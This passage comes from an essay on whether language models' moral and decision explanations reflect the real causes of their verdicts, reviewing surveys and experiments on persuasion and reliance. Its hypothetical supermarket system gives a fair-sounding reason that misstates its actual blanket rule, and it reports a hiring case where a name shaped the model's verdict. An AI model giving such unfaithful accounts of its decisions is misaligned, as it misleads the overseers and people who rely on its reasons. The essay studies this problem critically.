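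A survey of 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 on the moral competence of language models suggests that researchers had barely studied whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Of these papers, 33 asked for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the verdicts rested on those justifications.

Snoswell and colleagues' condition is about future cases, while faithfulness is about the verdict already given, so an explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. In many legal systems, for example, a court's published reasons bind later courts, whatever really moved the first judge. Those reasons can therefore be an accurate guide to later decisions even if they misdescribe how the first one was reached. A model that starts a new conversation has no such record of its earlier reasons, but a developer could supply one and instruct the model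 to follow it. This would contaminate a test of whether the stated principle had produced the original verdict, but it would help the model meet Snoswell and colleagues' condition. The developer would still have to check that the model followed the record and didn't interpret it to suit whatever was already driving its verdicts.

### Advice that a reader can check

Which side is right depends on what someone does with the explanation. Dana is asking for advice about her own life, so she can check most of the reply. She knows whether her friend had planned the weekend around her promise and whether anyone else could help. If the facts are right and she finds the argument convincing, she has a good reason to apologize, even if the order of the options decided the model's verdict. Babic and colleagues seem right in this case.

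Dana can't check what the reply leaves out, though. A model that can argue equally well for either verdict will give her a decent case for whichever one it happens to produce. If it answers "wrong" and argues well, she learns only that a good argument for "wrong" exists. She can partly protect herself by asking for the best case on the other side.

Dana may also treat the verdict as a second opinion, separate from the argument. If two friends and a chatbot all think she was wrong, she will probably take that more seriously than if only the friends do. But the chatbot's opinion should add weight only if its verdict depended on the facts of her case. She can assess an argument on its merits but not a bare opinion, so it matters how the chatbot reached its verdict.

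### A system that acts on its own

An autonomous system may make thousands of decisions that nobody reads. Suppose a supermarket uses a model to decide requests to swap shifts. The model refuses every request made with less than 24 hours' notice, whether or not anyone is affected, but explains each refusal by saying that a colleague had already planned around the rota. A manager reads 50 of these refusals, thinks the reason is fair and lets the system run unsupervised.

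In 48 of the 50 cases, a colleague would have been stranded, so the stated reason looked accurate. In December the shop had spare staff, and 40% of late requests would have caused no trouble. The manager expected the system to approve those requests, but it refused them all. Each explanation may have contained a good argument about fairness to colleagues, but the manager was using the explanations to predict what the system would do next, and for that purpose they were false.

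Judging the system by whether its rule can be justified wouldn't avoid this problem, because the manager has to know what the rule is to decide whether it's acceptable, and the explanations misstated it. The comparison with paracetamol also fails. Clinical trials support the use of a drug in patients like those in the trials, but a system that acts on its own will encounter cases unlike the ones in its tests.

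Lazar, a co-author of Snoswell and colleagues' survey, argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that such cases are unavoidable. As agents take on more kinds of work, the possible situations multiply too quickly for anyone to write a rule for each, and a person can't review every decision without losing the benefit of automation. The system therefore has to recognize the relevant reasons itself. Lazar accepts that a system good at recognizing reasons may still not act on them, and he calls the focus on recognition a bet.

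Even recognizing the relevant facts is harder outside the usual tests. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly every study gives the model a short case with the relevant facts already selected, and they compare selecting those facts to doing 99% of the work. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally did better on standard cases of this type than people without training in ethics. When the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, several models did worse. In the supermarket, the relevant fact might be one line in a long staff calendar.

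### What readers make of the stories

People tend to like models' moral advice. Scientific American describes a study in which students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators saw no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and a New York Times ethics columnist's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a model's moral evaluations got higher ratings than people's. The paper suggests that more impartial and nuanced justifications may explain why the gap was wider for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. Neither study tested faithfulness, because neither compared the model's answers with the process that produced them.

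Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, surveyed readers of stories that GPT-4 had written from measured causes. The stories explained conventional software's predictions about football, school exams and loans. In 93.2% of cases, the 66 general readers said the story gave a convincing interpretation of the prediction.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as finding that general users considered the stories more convincing than the technical explanations alone in 93% of cases for SHAP values and 90% for counterfactual explanations. The 2023 version doesn't support this. Its general readers never saw the SHAP values, so they couldn't compare the stories with them, and it gives no 90% figure for counterfactual stories.

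Without those values, the readers also couldn't tell whether a story named the right causes. One printed story even wrongly describes the applicant as living in his own house, while the table above it lists him as renting. The 36 data scientists in a separate survey did see the SHAP values and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases, but five complained that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

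Another survey by Martens and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much the real cause adds. In it, 82 people wrote explanations of why software had mislabelled six photographs, then compared them with GPT-4's. In one photograph, the software had labelled a lighthouse a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail when it was given this information, and that the lighthouse itself might look like a missile when it wasn't.

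Participants found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when GPT-4 had been given the measured cause, and 66.8% of the time when it hadn't. Having the measured cause added only 8.6 percentage points. Some of the stories written without it may still have named the correct cause, but most of the stories' appeal didn't depend on GPT-4 having the measurement.

The stories did help people understand the software. In a fourth survey, 68 people answered questions about loan decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a chart of the SHAP values.

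| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the credit decision (share who agreed with the software) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The largest gain is on the task a story could most easily help with, because the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. The second row is better evidence of understanding, since it covers a case the reader hasn't seen. The last row shows no effect on the decision. It measures agreement with the software, which can be wrong, so it can't show whether the decisions were good.

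### Does a story improve the decision?

Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people. Each person made 20 judgments, either about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The other groups also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each choice, participants learned whether they were right.

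The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but the data did not confirm this. People did follow the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style seemed to have a smaller one.

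These results can both be true if the explanations made people follow wrong predictions as well as right ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance did fall on wrong predictions. If r is the share of predictions that are right, a the increase in how often people follow the right ones, and b the increase in how often they follow the wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = r·a − (1 − r)·b.

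Suppose 70% of a model's predictions are right, and people without an explanation follow 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 71.5%. If an explanation leads them to follow 88% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is still 71.5%, because the extra mistakes cancel out the extra correct answers.

Persuasion can do harm even when the model is usually right. Without a story, people reject the prediction in 22.5% of cases, and the prediction is wrong in just over half of those. So a story that persuaded people to reverse a random selection of these rejections would slightly lower their accuracy.

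A faithful explanation could do better by persuading doubters when the verdict rests on relevant reasons. It would lead Dana to ignore a verdict decided by the order of the options and to take seriously one based on her friend's plans. The story about betrayed trust can't help her tell the two apart. Marusich and colleagues didn't test this advantage, since they didn't measure whether GPT-4o's explanations were faithful. Their tasks also had correct answers, and people could learn from feedback how far to trust the model, whereas Dana gets no such feedback.

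The harm from an unfaithful story therefore depends on what the reader would have done without it. If Dana already meant to apologize, an unfaithful story in favour of apologizing doesn't change what she does. But if she had good reasons for doubt, the story can mislead her into dismissing them.

A false reason can also harm people when the verdict stays the same, because they use reasons to decide what to do next. In Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment, the applicant's name affected how often the model called her overqualified. Someone told she is overqualified might leave a degree off her next application. If her name was the real problem, she has weakened her application and has no reason to suspect discrimination or complain about it.
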